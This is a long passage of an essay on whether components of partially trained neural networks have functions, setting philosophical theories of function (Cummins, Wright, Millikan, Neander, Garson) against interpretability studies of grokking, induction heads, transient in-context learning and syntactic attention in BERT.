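# Functions and Goals in Partially Trained Neural Networks

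## What does it mean to say that a part of a network is for something?

A neural network is a computing system that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Its inner workings are not written by hand but develop through training, a long series of small corrections. Researchers then try to work out what the various parts are for, mostly in networks that have finished training. The answer is less clear midway through training, when a part may already improve the predictions a little and later come to do something more elaborate. Whether that part already has a purpose, and which one, depends partly on how the network works and partly on what "for" means, which is a much older question.

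A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A large model has billions of them. A component is any part of a network that someone can single out and test: a weight, a neuron, an attention head (a unit that lets the network draw on earlier words while it processes the current one), a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, or a circuit of several of these. This definition is deliberately loose because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, neurons, parameters and attention heads often don't correspond neatly to functional roles.

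The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Training reduces it by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that locally lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η(∂L/∂w), where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L rises as w rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each step depends only on how small changes to the current weights would affect the loss, not on anything later in training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment of training.

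Some attention heads change roles during training. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it then. A function-vector head contributes an encoding of the task that a few worked examples in the input have in common. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked individual heads and found that many strong function-vector heads start out with induction scores comparable to those of induction heads. Their induction scores then fall as their function-vector scores rise. Heads that end as induction heads have low function-vector scores throughout training.

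Some heads perform induction at a checkpoint halfway through training and later encode tasks. One could say that such a head is for induction at that checkpoint, because that is what it does. One could also say that it is for encoding tasks but unfinished, or that it is not for anything yet and just happens to help.

### Causal role, intention and proper function

People use "function" for at least three different things, and some of the disagreement about the half-trained head comes from running them together.

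A component's causal role is what it now contributes to what the system does, whatever its history. Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) gave this notion its standard philosophical form. Scientists often explain a system's complicated capacity by the simpler capacities of its parts and the way they are organised. An assembly line can make a product because each station can do a small task and the tasks happen in the right order. A station's function is whichever of its capacities the explanation relies on. More exactly, an item x functions as a φ-er in a system s, relative to an analysis A of s's ability to ψ, if and only if x can φ in s and A adequately accounts for s's ability to ψ partly by appealing to x's ability to φ.

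Much of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, takes this approach. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), networks learn algorithms, with different parts learning different steps, and the field's task is to describe what each part does. By this standard, the half-trained head is hardly a puzzle. If a good account of how the checkpoint predicts repeated text appeals to the head's ability to do induction, then induction is the head's function in that checkpoint, relative to that account.

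Cummins leaves the designer's intention out of his theory. Someone may intend a device to prevent accidents even though it can't. Brains have no designer, archaeologists dig up devices whose makers' purposes nobody knows, and Cummins expected real and intended function to diverge in "complex computers" as well. That expectation has held up fairly well for neural networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says they "aren't built; they're grown". Engineers decide how many heads a network has and which loss to reduce, but they don't usually decide that a particular head will encode tasks, so there is usually no intention to consult.

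An item's proper function is what it is for, as opposed to what it merely does. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is what hearts are for, so a theory of proper function has to separate functions from accidents. The theory also has to allow malfunction, because a heart too diseased to pump is still an organ for pumping, which is why it counts as diseased. And "hearts are there to pump blood" sounds like at least part of an explanation of why animals have hearts, while "hearts are there to thump" does not.

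For Cummins, whether making a thumping noise counts as a function of the heart depends on what is being explained. If a psychologist explained some effect of the heartbeat on the mind, "noise-maker" would be a perfectly good function. Talk of functions is strained when we explain the noise of the whole circulatory system by the noises of its parts. That explanation would be trivial, because the parts' capacities would be much the same in kind as the capacity they explain, and their organisation would add very little to the explanation. On this view, pumping stands out because of the analysis people usually have in mind when they talk about hearts.

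Malfunction is harder for Cummins to explain, because his definition requires that an item be able to do what it functions as doing. By that definition, a heart that cannot pump does not have pumping as its function. Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, made this her main complaint against theories that define functions only by present properties, and added the case of a can opener that will not open a can however one forces it. She argued that Cummins had defined what it is to function *as* something, not what it is to *have* a function. Clouds, for example, function as rain producers in the water cycle but have no purpose.

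According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, some defenders of causal roles hold that biology can do without a naturalistic notion of malfunction, while others equate abnormal functioning with statistically unusual functioning. Rubner, in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, tries to distinguish function from both accident and dysfunction by defining an item's function as a typical way in which items of its type contribute to what the system containing them can do.

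Cummins denies that a part's function in a natural system has to explain why the part is there. We can't deduce that there is a heart from the fact that blood circulates, since an artificial pump would do as well. Even a valid deduction would not be enough, because we can work out the height of a building from its shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the building is there. He argued that citing a thing's function explains why it is there only if the thing is an artefact, because someone put it there for a reason.

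### Functions from past selection

According to selected-effects theories, by contrast, hearts are there because of what earlier hearts did. Justin Garson explains the reasoning with zebra stripes. Stripes deter biting flies, which in the past helped striped zebras leave more offspring than stripeless ones. Present stripes are therefore partly caused by past deterrence, not by the deterrence they produce now. On this view, a trait's function depends on its history, so a trait can have a function that its present condition prevents it from performing.

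Philosophers have defined function in several ways, and the differences begin to matter outside biology. Godfrey-Smith (1993) judged in *Functions* that Larry Wright's 1973 article changed the direction of the debate and that much of the later literature refined it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright's analysis holds that the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a consequence of X's being there and X is there because it does Z.

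Wright's account adds to a bare causal role the requirement that a part is there because of what it does. The heart's presence results in both thumping and pumping, but only pumping helps explain why there are hearts. Wright wanted one formula for organs and artefacts, so he read "does" without a tense, which allows a part of a machine to be there because of what it will do.

This generality creates problems. It is unclear how the analysis allows for malfunction, since pumping is not a consequence of a heart that cannot pump. The "because" in Wright's formula also makes it too broad. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and the current explains why he is still gripping, so by the formula the function of his grip is to let the current through. Wright conceded the case and later required the effect to be a "virtue",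 which for products of natural selection means an adaptive effect.

Millikan replaces the tenseless "because" with a specific kind of history. Very roughly, an item has F as a proper function if it is a reproduction (such as a copy, or a copy of a copy) of earlier items that performed F, partly because of properties passed on by the copying, and if it exists because they performed F. The item itself need not be able to do F, so a diseased heart keeps its function. A further clause covers new products. If a device has F as its function and normally performs F by producing a certain sort of item, that item has F as a derived proper function. The definition is meant to cover words, customs and learned behaviour as well as organs.

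Some readers will find Millikan's reliance on history too strong. If scattered molecules came together by chance into an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would circulate blood but, on her definition, would have no function. Millikan accepts this. Her definition is theoretical, like the chemist's definition of water, and she thinks the double's heart resembles a heart with a function much as fool's gold resembles gold.

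Karen Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, explicitly names natural selection as the process that does the explaining. In her formula for physiology, an item's proper function is to do what items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and that led natural selection to favour the genotype behind the item. Inclusive fitness is, roughly, an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes, through relatives as well as offspring. The formula rules out the case of the man on the pole, since natural selection did not favour his grip for letting current through. It also makes clear that the relevant history is that of the type of item, not of the individual heart. Neander disagreed with Millikan about method, because she thought conceptual analysis had a proper place in defending the theory, but they agreed about the function of the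 heart.

None of these formulations fits an attention head without adjustment. Neander's refers to ancestors and genotypes, and a head has neither. Millikan's main clause requires copying, whereas gradient descent repeatedly alters the same head in place, though Garson thinks that outlasting rivals can confer a function without copying. Wright's comes closest, if X is defined carefully. The network has a slot for the head because an engineer included one in the design. Training might explain why the head's weights have their current values, so X must be the head as it is now configured.

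### Meanings and goals

Proper functions are also important in the philosophy of mind, particularly in teleosemantics, which explains what an internal state represents by the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use it. One problem these theories address is misrepresentation. Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and mistakes it for a cat. If a brain state represented whatever caused it, this would not be an error, because the paper would be one of the things the state represents. If representation instead depends on function, the state represents a cat because the mechanism that produced it has the function of producing it in response to cats. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) adapts ideas from this tradition to AI systems. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss, but notes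 that weights, unlike mutations, do not change at random. On any such view, if it is unclear what a half-trained component is for, it may also be unclear what its activity represents.

A component's function differs from a system's goal, which is an outcome that the whole system steers its behaviour towards across varied circumstances. The upright part of a sundial has the function of casting a shadow that shows the hour, but the sundial has no goal. In Cummins's account, functions belong to the parts of a containing system, so even a whole organism has a function only when considered as part of something larger, such as a hive or an ecosystem. An induction head could therefore have a definite function in a network that has no goals of any kind. The training procedure, which is not part of the network, reduces the loss, so low loss is not automatically a goal of the network.

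### A part without a finished history

Selected-effects theories were developed around organs, which inherit their functions. Even an embryo's half-formed heart is for pumping, because its function comes from ancestral hearts and doesn't depend on what it has done so far. A half-trained head has no ancestors to inherit a function from. If any selection gives it a function, that selection acts on the head itself during training and is still going on at a mid-training checkpoint.

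The head that moves from induction to encoding tasks is a problem for theories of function based only on a part's history. Suppose its useful effects up to the checkpoint come almost entirely from induction. These theories then imply that induction is its function, if it has one. The later decline in its induction score would then look like the start of a malfunction, which is odd because the head is getting better at something else. One could avoid this conclusion by calling the early phase a stage on the way to the head's real function, but then its present function would depend on future events that might not happen if training stopped or the data changed.

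Other heads stop doing induction during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) screened every head independently at successive checkpoints of three models in the one-billion-parameter class. The capacity for induction appears early in all three, but the heads that implement it keep changing, and some of those that drop out had shown the pattern strongly. For a time, such a head did what a lasting induction head does. Perhaps it had the function and lost it, or perhaps its contribution was only ever a useful accident. We cannot tell which from its causal role at the time. Observing more of training would help show which corrections kept the head as it was, and why. As *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes, interpretability research has so far mostly described what trained networks have learned, and much less how and why the mechanisms form.

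The concept of malfunction becomes just as hard to apply. A head early in training that picks out the right earlier word only some of the time may be failing at its function, or it may not have one yet. Rubner appeals to what is typical of a type, but training has not yet settled the head's type. Wright, Millikan and Neander do not specify how much history a part needs before it has a function, or whether there is a sharp threshold. The answer makes no difference for a heart, which has millions of years of selection behind it.

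## What are components doing before training has finished?

Researchers have two main ways to study a part of a partially trained network. They can ablate the part, which means switching it off in a checkpoint and seeing which predictions get worse. This shows the part's causal role at that point in training. They can also learn about the part's history by comparing successive checkpoints, or by interfering with training and seeing what then fails to develop. The two kinds of evidence can differ because a network may need a part in order to develop something else, but later work well without it.

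### A circuit that forms before it shows

The clearest case is a small network that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, the attention-based kind of network behind most language models, on addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 is 7. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

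The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training sums. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It treats each number as an amount of rotation. At a frequency k, which is a whole number, each unit is k/113 of a full turn. At k = 14, turning by 100 units and then by 20 more ends at 0.867 of a turn, exactly where turning by 7 units would end. Written as an angle, each unit is w = 2πk/113, and the network represents a number a by sin(wa) and cos(wa). Its attention heads and neurons combine the two inputs using the identity

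cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a matching one for the sine. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

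Ablations support this account. Ten directions in the neurons' activity carry the five frequencies to the output, a sine and a cosine for each. When Nanda and colleagues removed those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. When they kept only those ten, the loss was half that of the intact network, so the remaining activity was, if anything, increasing the loss.

To see when the circuit formed, they applied two measures to earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when almost everything except the five frequencies is removed from the output, so it shows how well the circuit would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when only those five frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should draw a little on every frequency, so removing five should barely affect them.

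For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorises. Its loss on the training sums falls and so does the excluded loss, so it does not yet depend on the five frequencies. The circuit forms between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Excluded loss rises because the network increasingly relies on the five frequencies, even for sums it has already memorised, and restricted loss starts to fall. The ordinary training and test losses stay flat, and the network still does badly on new sums. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, in a phase Nanda and colleagues call cleanup, the network loses its memorised answers and the test loss suddenly drops.

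For about 8,000 epochs, a circuit for addition was forming in a network that still failed on new sums. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers interferes with the general method until the cleanup phase of training. At epoch 8,000, the circuit was already contributing to the network's answers to the sums it had trained on, although someone who judged the network by its answers to new sums would have concluded that it had only memorised.

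In the same study, the circuit grew between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 while the training loss stayed flat, so better predictions can't have driven its growth. The sum of the squared weights fell during this period. Training included weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, and the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. Nanda and colleagues concluded that weight decay probably drove the change. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without it or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), grokking did not happen at all. Whether or not this counts as selection, the pressure on the circuit was not simply to predict better.

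Both measures rely on hindsight. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies in the finished network and then looked for them at earlier stages. At epoch 2,000, nobody could have known which five to look for. This matters less for excluded loss. If deleting certain frequencies makes a checkpoint worse at its training sums, that is a fact about the checkpoint, however the researchers chose the frequencies. But restricted loss measures how much of the final solution a checkpoint already contains, so it depends on what happens later in training.

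*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a later study of a simpler network without attention heads, attributes the emergence of particular frequencies from random weights to a "lottery ticket mechanism". The phrase usually refers to a part of a network whose random starting weights happen to suit it to the task, so on this kind of explanation, a component's development depends partly on chance.

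### Parts that need partners

The addition circuit was useful before its effect was visible in the test results, but parts of an induction circuit may be almost useless until the other parts exist.

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer to find the right word. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, and the network should now predict C. The induction head has to find the word that came after the earlier B, but C alone contains no information about the word before it. The previous-token head copies information about each word to the next position. The position of C then contains information about B, which the induction head can match with the current word before it copies C to the output.

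*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reported that induction heads form in a short window of training, when models also get sharply better at in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a pattern or task from the input without any change to the weights. The window did not line up with any scheduled change in the training settings, and small models trained on different data went through the same change. Afterward, the models were worse at predicting the next word when a word reappeared but was followed by a different word than before, which is the mistake a mechanism that predicts repetition would make.

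Much of this evidence is about timing, and two things can appear together without one causing the other. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also cites ablations as evidence that induction heads support in-context learning in attention-only models. Such ablations show that the heads play a causal role at the checkpoint tested, but they don't explain why the heads appear so abruptly.

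In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied that question by interfering with training. Their network had two layers of attention heads. Each input contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character that matched one of the first two. The network had to give the matching label. Labels changed at random from one input to the next, so memorising them would not help.

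For a while the network guessed between the two labels in the input and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%, as induction heads formed in the second layer. All eight heads in that layer did some induction. Accuracy was still around 98% with only the strongest head switched off, and also with only the strongest head left on. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference, although several of them could perform well on their own. Ablating one head at a time would therefore have missed most of the heads that could do the task.

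When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head, it still learned the task, whichever head they left on, but more slowly. The extra heads sped up learning, although the finished network could largely do without them. Early in training, the first-layer heads contributed to the predictions directly, but by the end they affected them only through the second layer.

A toy model shows why the improvement is sudden. It replaces the vectors that Singh and colleagues used with three single numbers, a, b and c, and its loss is ½(1 − abc)². The numbers have to reach a product of 1, as three parts of a circuit have to work together. The gradient for a is −(1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, a step of gradient descent with step size η raises a by about 0.01η. If b and c were already 1, the same step would raise a by 0.9η, about ninety times as much. Each part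 therefore improves slowly while the others are poor, and then all of them improve quickly together.

Singh and colleagues tested this in the real network with a method called clamping, in which they supplied some of the circuit's computations in finished form from the start and let the network learn the rest. When they supplied everything except the copying of the label to the output, the network learned that copying with no sudden jump. When they supplied only the first layer's work, the jump remained but took about 75,000 training steps rather than 200,000. They concluded that three parts interact: the first layer's copying of earlier information, the matching of the current item to a previous one, and the copying of the label to the output. Adding more character classes delayed the matching, and adding more labels delayed the label copying.

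This study shows both the present roles of components and their history, and its evidence about history comes from experiments as well as from observing checkpoints. It also makes half-formed components harder to describe, because contributing to the network's learning is a different role from contributing to its performance. A previous-token head may barely reduce the loss when it first forms, if no induction head yet uses its output, but it greatly affects how fast the other parts of its circuit improve. An ablation at a single checkpoint tests only the head's contribution to performance.

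The network in these experiments is tiny compared with a commercial language model, and Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used an even smaller one to get exact results in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and they found that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head's emergence. The training time until it emerges grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length takes about four times as much training. The process is less orderly in larger models. In billion-parameter models, for example, the set of heads that act as induction heads changes during training.

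### Heads and features that change their work

Attention heads start out much alike. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied how the heads come to differ. They tracked a measure of how much information each head's weights contain while training a small language model with two layers of attention heads.

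The measure depends on how precisely the loss pins down the weights. Take all the nearby settings of one head's weights that keep the loss within a margin t of its current value, and let V(t) be the volume they fill. Then the coefficient is

λ = −lim log₂[V(t/2)/V(t)], as t shrinks towards 0.

If a single weight x affects the loss as x², halving the margin shrinks the permitted range by a factor of √2, and λ is 1/2. If it affects the loss as x⁴, the loss is flatter near its minimum, the range shrinks less, and λ is 1/4. A high coefficient means that the head's weights must be set precisely. The coefficient is "refined" because Wang and colleagues calculated it for individual heads, sometimes on only one kind of text.

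The heads' curves began close together and then separated. An algorithm that grouped the heads only by the shapes of their curves produced groups that matched the types the researchers had identified from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads with high coefficients tended to have memorised many multigrams, which are common sequences of words or word pieces, sometimes with gaps. Heads with low coefficients followed simpler rules such as induction or matching brackets. Two induction heads ended with nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text but different ones on computer code, and ablations confirmed that one was more involved in predicting punctuation and special characters.

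Some attention heads changed roles during training. Heads that ended as previous-token or induction heads helped to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 but had taken on other roles by step 50,000. A group of first-layer heads changed less obviously. They handled multigrams throughout, but gradually stopped handling some of the simple ones and began to pass information to second-layer heads that handled more complex ones. Ablating one of these first-layer heads impaired bracket matching at the end of training, but had impaired a different set of patterns at step 8,500. Disrupting the information passed from this group to a bracket-matching head worsened predictions of nested brackets, starting at about the time the heads seemed to change roles.

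The ablations show what a head contributed at several moments in training, and the curves show how much structure it contained over time. Neither explains what caused the change, although Wang and colleagues suspect that patterns in the training data drive it. A theoretical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests that the number of heads matters too. With more heads, some of them moved further from the heads' shared average direction. The method of estimating the coefficient assumes that the network is at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of heads more than the exact values.

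A feature is a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to some recognisable pattern. Unlike a head, which keeps its place in the network even as its function changes, a feature has no fixed place, so it is harder to tell when two checkpoints contain the same one. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used a tool called a crosscoder to match features across 32 training checkpoints from each of two public Pythia language models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. The crosscoder describes the activity at all 32 checkpoints with one shared list of features, but gives each feature a separate direction and strength at each checkpoint. A strength near zero means the feature is absent at that stage.

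Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Some developed gradually and others abruptly, and most then lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Simpler features tended to form earlier, though the correlation between complexity and timing was modest (0.31, in a sample of 100 features whose complexity was rated by another language model). In the larger model, features that respond to the previous word formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads.

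Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each feature helped with particular tasks. One was choosing the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where a singular noun stands between a plural subject and its verb. Features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark the phrase in between, or the point where it ends, came later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different points in training, while the network continued to do the task.

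This is limited evidence about both causal roles and history. The estimates of each feature's contribution rely partly on a linear approximation, which the researchers backed up with ablations, but the researchers did not intervene in training. A feature's history also depends on what counts as the same feature. Most features changed direction so sharply around step 1,000 that their earlier and later directions were nearly at right angles. The crosscoder treats both directions as one feature because it pairs them with the same shared activations on the same text. Someone who identified components by their direction would say that one component had disappeared and another had replaced it.

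### Abilities that appear and fade

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that further training can weaken a useful ability a network has already acquired.

They gave a 12-layer transformer sequences of handwritten characters and labels, followed by a character whose label it had to supply. This time each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, and the input always included an example of the same kind as the final character. The network could either copy the label from that example, which is in-context learning, or memorise the labels in its weights. To find out which method it was using, the researchers tested it on inputs where they had randomly replaced the usual labels with 0 and 1, so that memorised labels were no help.

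In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings did not show the decline because it stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the peak, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million. The same rise and decline occurred in networks of different depths and with data derived from a language model's word representations. Including more kinds of character in the training data made the decline more gradual, and penalising large weights seemed to prevent it. Singh and colleagues compare the result to grokking in reverse, since the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

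These tests show what the whole network could do at each stage. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) made the components' role clearer by reproducing the rise and fall of in-context learning in a two-layer network. A mixed strategy replaced in-context learning. The network had learned which label went with each kind of character, but it could give that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the input, even next to the wrong character.

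The second-layer induction heads stayed almost the same when the network changed strategy, but the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous item and attended to their own position instead. To check this, the researchers exchanged weights between checkpoints from the same run. After the initial plateau in training, giving earlier checkpoints the final second-layer weights made little difference to their behaviour. But freezing the first layer at a given checkpoint kept the network's behaviour as it was at that checkpoint. The change in the first layer therefore accounts for the change of strategy.

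This complicates the idea that a component's role belongs to the component. The second-layer heads kept picking out a label and copying it to the output, but they became part of a different way of solving the task. Their function stayed the same if we describe it narrowly, as copying the label that the match picks out, but it changed if their function was to support in-context learning. Cummins's approach allows both answers, one for each capacity being analyzed.

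The shared heads also help explain why in-context learning appears. A network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the second-layer weights from the end of the ordinary run. Those weights might have kept some trace of the earlier in-context learning, so the researchers also tried second-layer weights from a network trained only on data that the mixed strategy could solve. These helped too, but only if they were taken between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Earlier weights had not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised.

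A toy model again makes the interaction easier to follow. With single numbers in place of vectors and every target set to 1, the loss is

((1 − abc)² + μ)(1 − dbc)² + α(ad)².

The first bracket stands for in-context learning and the second for the mixed strategy. Both use b and c, the shared second-layer parts. The last term penalises a and d for being nonzero together, because the first layer cannot easily do both jobs. Because μ is positive, getting abc right still leaves some loss, while getting dbc right with a at zero leaves none. In the full model, d has more dimensions than a, so it takes longer to learn. As a result, a rises first, along with b and c, then falls back to zero as d grows.

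Singh and colleagues call this "backwards hysteresis", where a later strategy affects an earlier one. The effect is possible because the later, mixed strategy was already forming slowly, and its half-built parts made in-context learning easier. Based on the model, they also tried to preserve in-context learning by making the matching example in the input identical to the test character, rather than just another example of the same kind. In-context learning then persisted, and it showed no sign of declining in a larger network either.

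Exchanging weights shows the heads' causal roles at many stages, and the altered training runs show how the heads developed. Together, these experiments make this one of the best-documented cases of a component that keeps performing the same operation while its contribution to the network changes. The setting is artificial, though, so language models may not lose in-context learning in the same way.

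### What a finished network can hide

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) prevented a structure from forming in BERT to test whether it mattered. BERT is a masked language model, which learns by filling in words missing from a sentence. In such models, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, when the model fills in the missing verb in "The bird ___ nests", one head may attend mainly to the subject, "bird", and another to the object, "nests". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

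Earlier researchers had found such heads in trained models and shown that removing them did more damage than removing other heads. Chen and colleagues tracked the structure through training. It appeared abruptly at around step 20,000, as the loss dropped steeply. Immediately afterwards, the models improved on a test of difficult grammar in which they had to prefer an acceptable sentence to an unacceptable one. The order was the same in three runs with different random starting weights.

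The researchers then added a term λΣγ to the loss, where γ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically connected words and the sum runs over all such pairs. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. When the penalty applied throughout training, the model developed neither syntactic attention nor the grammatical ability. Rewarding syntactic attention made both appear earlier but left the model worse in the long run.

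Syntactic attention was apparently necessary for grammar, but having more of it did not make a model better. Chen and colleagues think it competes with another useful strategy, because models prevented from developing it showed a separate early improvement at about step 6,000. Penalising syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model than ordinary training did, even after both models had acquired the structure and the grammar, though the advantage faded over longer runs. Continuing the penalty after the other strategy emerged did lasting harm to the model.

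This is unusually direct evidence about history, but the penalty applies to any attention between grammatically connected words, whatever its purpose. It may have deprived the models of other information they needed, as well as stopping the specialised heads from forming.

Naomi Saphra, a member of the team, has argued that interpretability needs more experiments like this one. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, is named after what she sees as the common mistake of explaining a finished network without looking at how it developed. She argues that a trained network may contain parts that did something early in training but are now vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may also contain side effects of training that were never useful. Some parts might depend on others that developed earlier, and some might have outcompeted alternatives. Someone who sees only the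 last checkpoint can easily mistake any of these for a part the network needs.

Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* compares the problem with one in biology. The eggs of the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, have markings that differ from one female to the next. European scientists first took the markings for camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed instead that they let a bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Several observations supported his idea. The cuckoo's favourite hosts have the most individual markings. Birds on continents with a long history of such parasites have more elaborate eggs. When a host species spreads to an island without parasites, it loses its markings over generations.

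On this basis, Saphra distinguishes between observing a trait, finding that it correlates with something else, and intervening on it. Each can be done with a finished model or over the course of training. For example, watching syntactic attention develop during training suggested that grammatical ability depended on it, and suppressing it gave much stronger support to that conclusion. Across 25 separately trained models, however, the amount of syntactic attention at the end of training had no significant correlation with loss or grammatical ability, so someone with only that result might have dismissed it as irrelevant.

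Even an ablation can mislead. Suppose the specialised heads were useful early in training and the network later found a better method, but by then other parts had adjusted to the heads' presence. Removing the heads would disrupt those parts and damage performance, even though the heads no longer did their original job. Conversely, a part may look unimportant at the end of training even though the final solution could not have developed without it, much as webbing used for gliding might come before wings.

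In networks that classify images, individual neurons often respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra points out that preventing these neurons from developing during training improves performance. They may be unneeded leftovers from an early stage of training, or they may even hold the network back.

Her argument is persuasive as a warning, but she does not claim that every question about a network requires knowing its history. Researchers can establish from the last checkpoint alone that a neuron responds to a certain pattern, just as people knew that hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution. She also accepts that watching training is no substitute for intervening in it. Studying a model's history is also difficult in practice, because companies that give researchers some access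 to a model's inner workings rarely release its intermediate checkpoints, and access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still.

Calling a part vestigial also implies that it once had a use, so the claim needs evidence from earlier checkpoints as well as the last one. The experiment on syntactic attention supplies only some of that evidence. Grammar failed to develop when the structure was blocked throughout training, but that result would be the same whether the specialised heads still contribute to grammar in the finished model or only helped to build the parts that do.

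## Is gradient descent a selection process that gives components functions?

Zebras' stripes evolved in a population in which some zebras left more offspring than others. Training usually involves a single network, whose weights have no offspring, and gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight instead of trying out variants and discarding the bad ones. Even so, a trained component, like a zebra's stripes, seems to be there partly because of what it does. If this resemblance is close enough for training to count as selection, training can give components proper functions. If not, an attention head that does induction halfway through training has only a causal role, unless its function comes from somewhere else.

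### Functions without copying

The traditional selected-effects theory restricts functions to things that reproduce or are copied. Garson's generalized selected-effects theory drops that restriction and defines a trait's function as an activity that caused its differential reproduction or its differential retention in a population, where differential retention means that some members last longer than others. Neurons don't reproduce, for example, but some outlast others because of what they do.

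Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, describe the simplest case. Two neurons in a rat's brain, N1 and N2, connect to the same target neuron through synapses S1 and S2 respectively. Whenever the target neuron fires, the rat starts to feed. The rat is in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not, and N1 happens to respond to red things and N2 to blue ones. When the rat approaches something red, S1 is active and the rat gets food. When it approaches something blue, S2 is active and the rat gets no food. Suppose its brain therefore keeps S1 and eliminates S2. S1 now has the function of causing feeding, because it outlasted S2 by causing feeding.

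The example is also meant to answer an objection to teleosemantics. If functions came only from evolution, it would be hard to explain how anyone could represent things their ancestors never met, such as traffic lights. But if a synapse can acquire a function within one lifetime, its activity can come to represent something new. On the usual version of teleosemantics, S1's activity represents something edible, because feeding succeeds only if there is food. On Neander's version, it represents something red, because S1's function is to respond to red things.

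Real brains may work somewhat like this. A widely accepted hypothesis is that certain neurons release dopamine when a reward is better than expected, and Garson and Papineau think it plausible that the dopamine strengthens only the synapses that helped produce the rewarded behaviour. This is fairly similar to training, because in both cases a signal about the whole system's performance changes many separate connections.

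Garson's main argument for the theory is that the traditional theory's demand for copying looks arbitrary. Philosophers accept the traditional theory because it explains why traits exist and how they can malfunction, and a history of retention explains both just as well. If S1 survived because it caused feeding, then causing feeding is part of the reason S1 is there, and damage to S1 would not change that history.

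Justine Kingsbury sees merit in requiring reproduction for selection. Someone who weighs two hypotheses and keeps one has sorted them, but she holds that this is not yet selection, because neither hypothesis has reproduced. Garson and Papineau reject one way of meeting this requirement, which is to treat later synapses as copies of the earlier synapse whose success made them possible. If a parent enjoys her first child so much that she decides to have a second, the second is still not a copy of the first.

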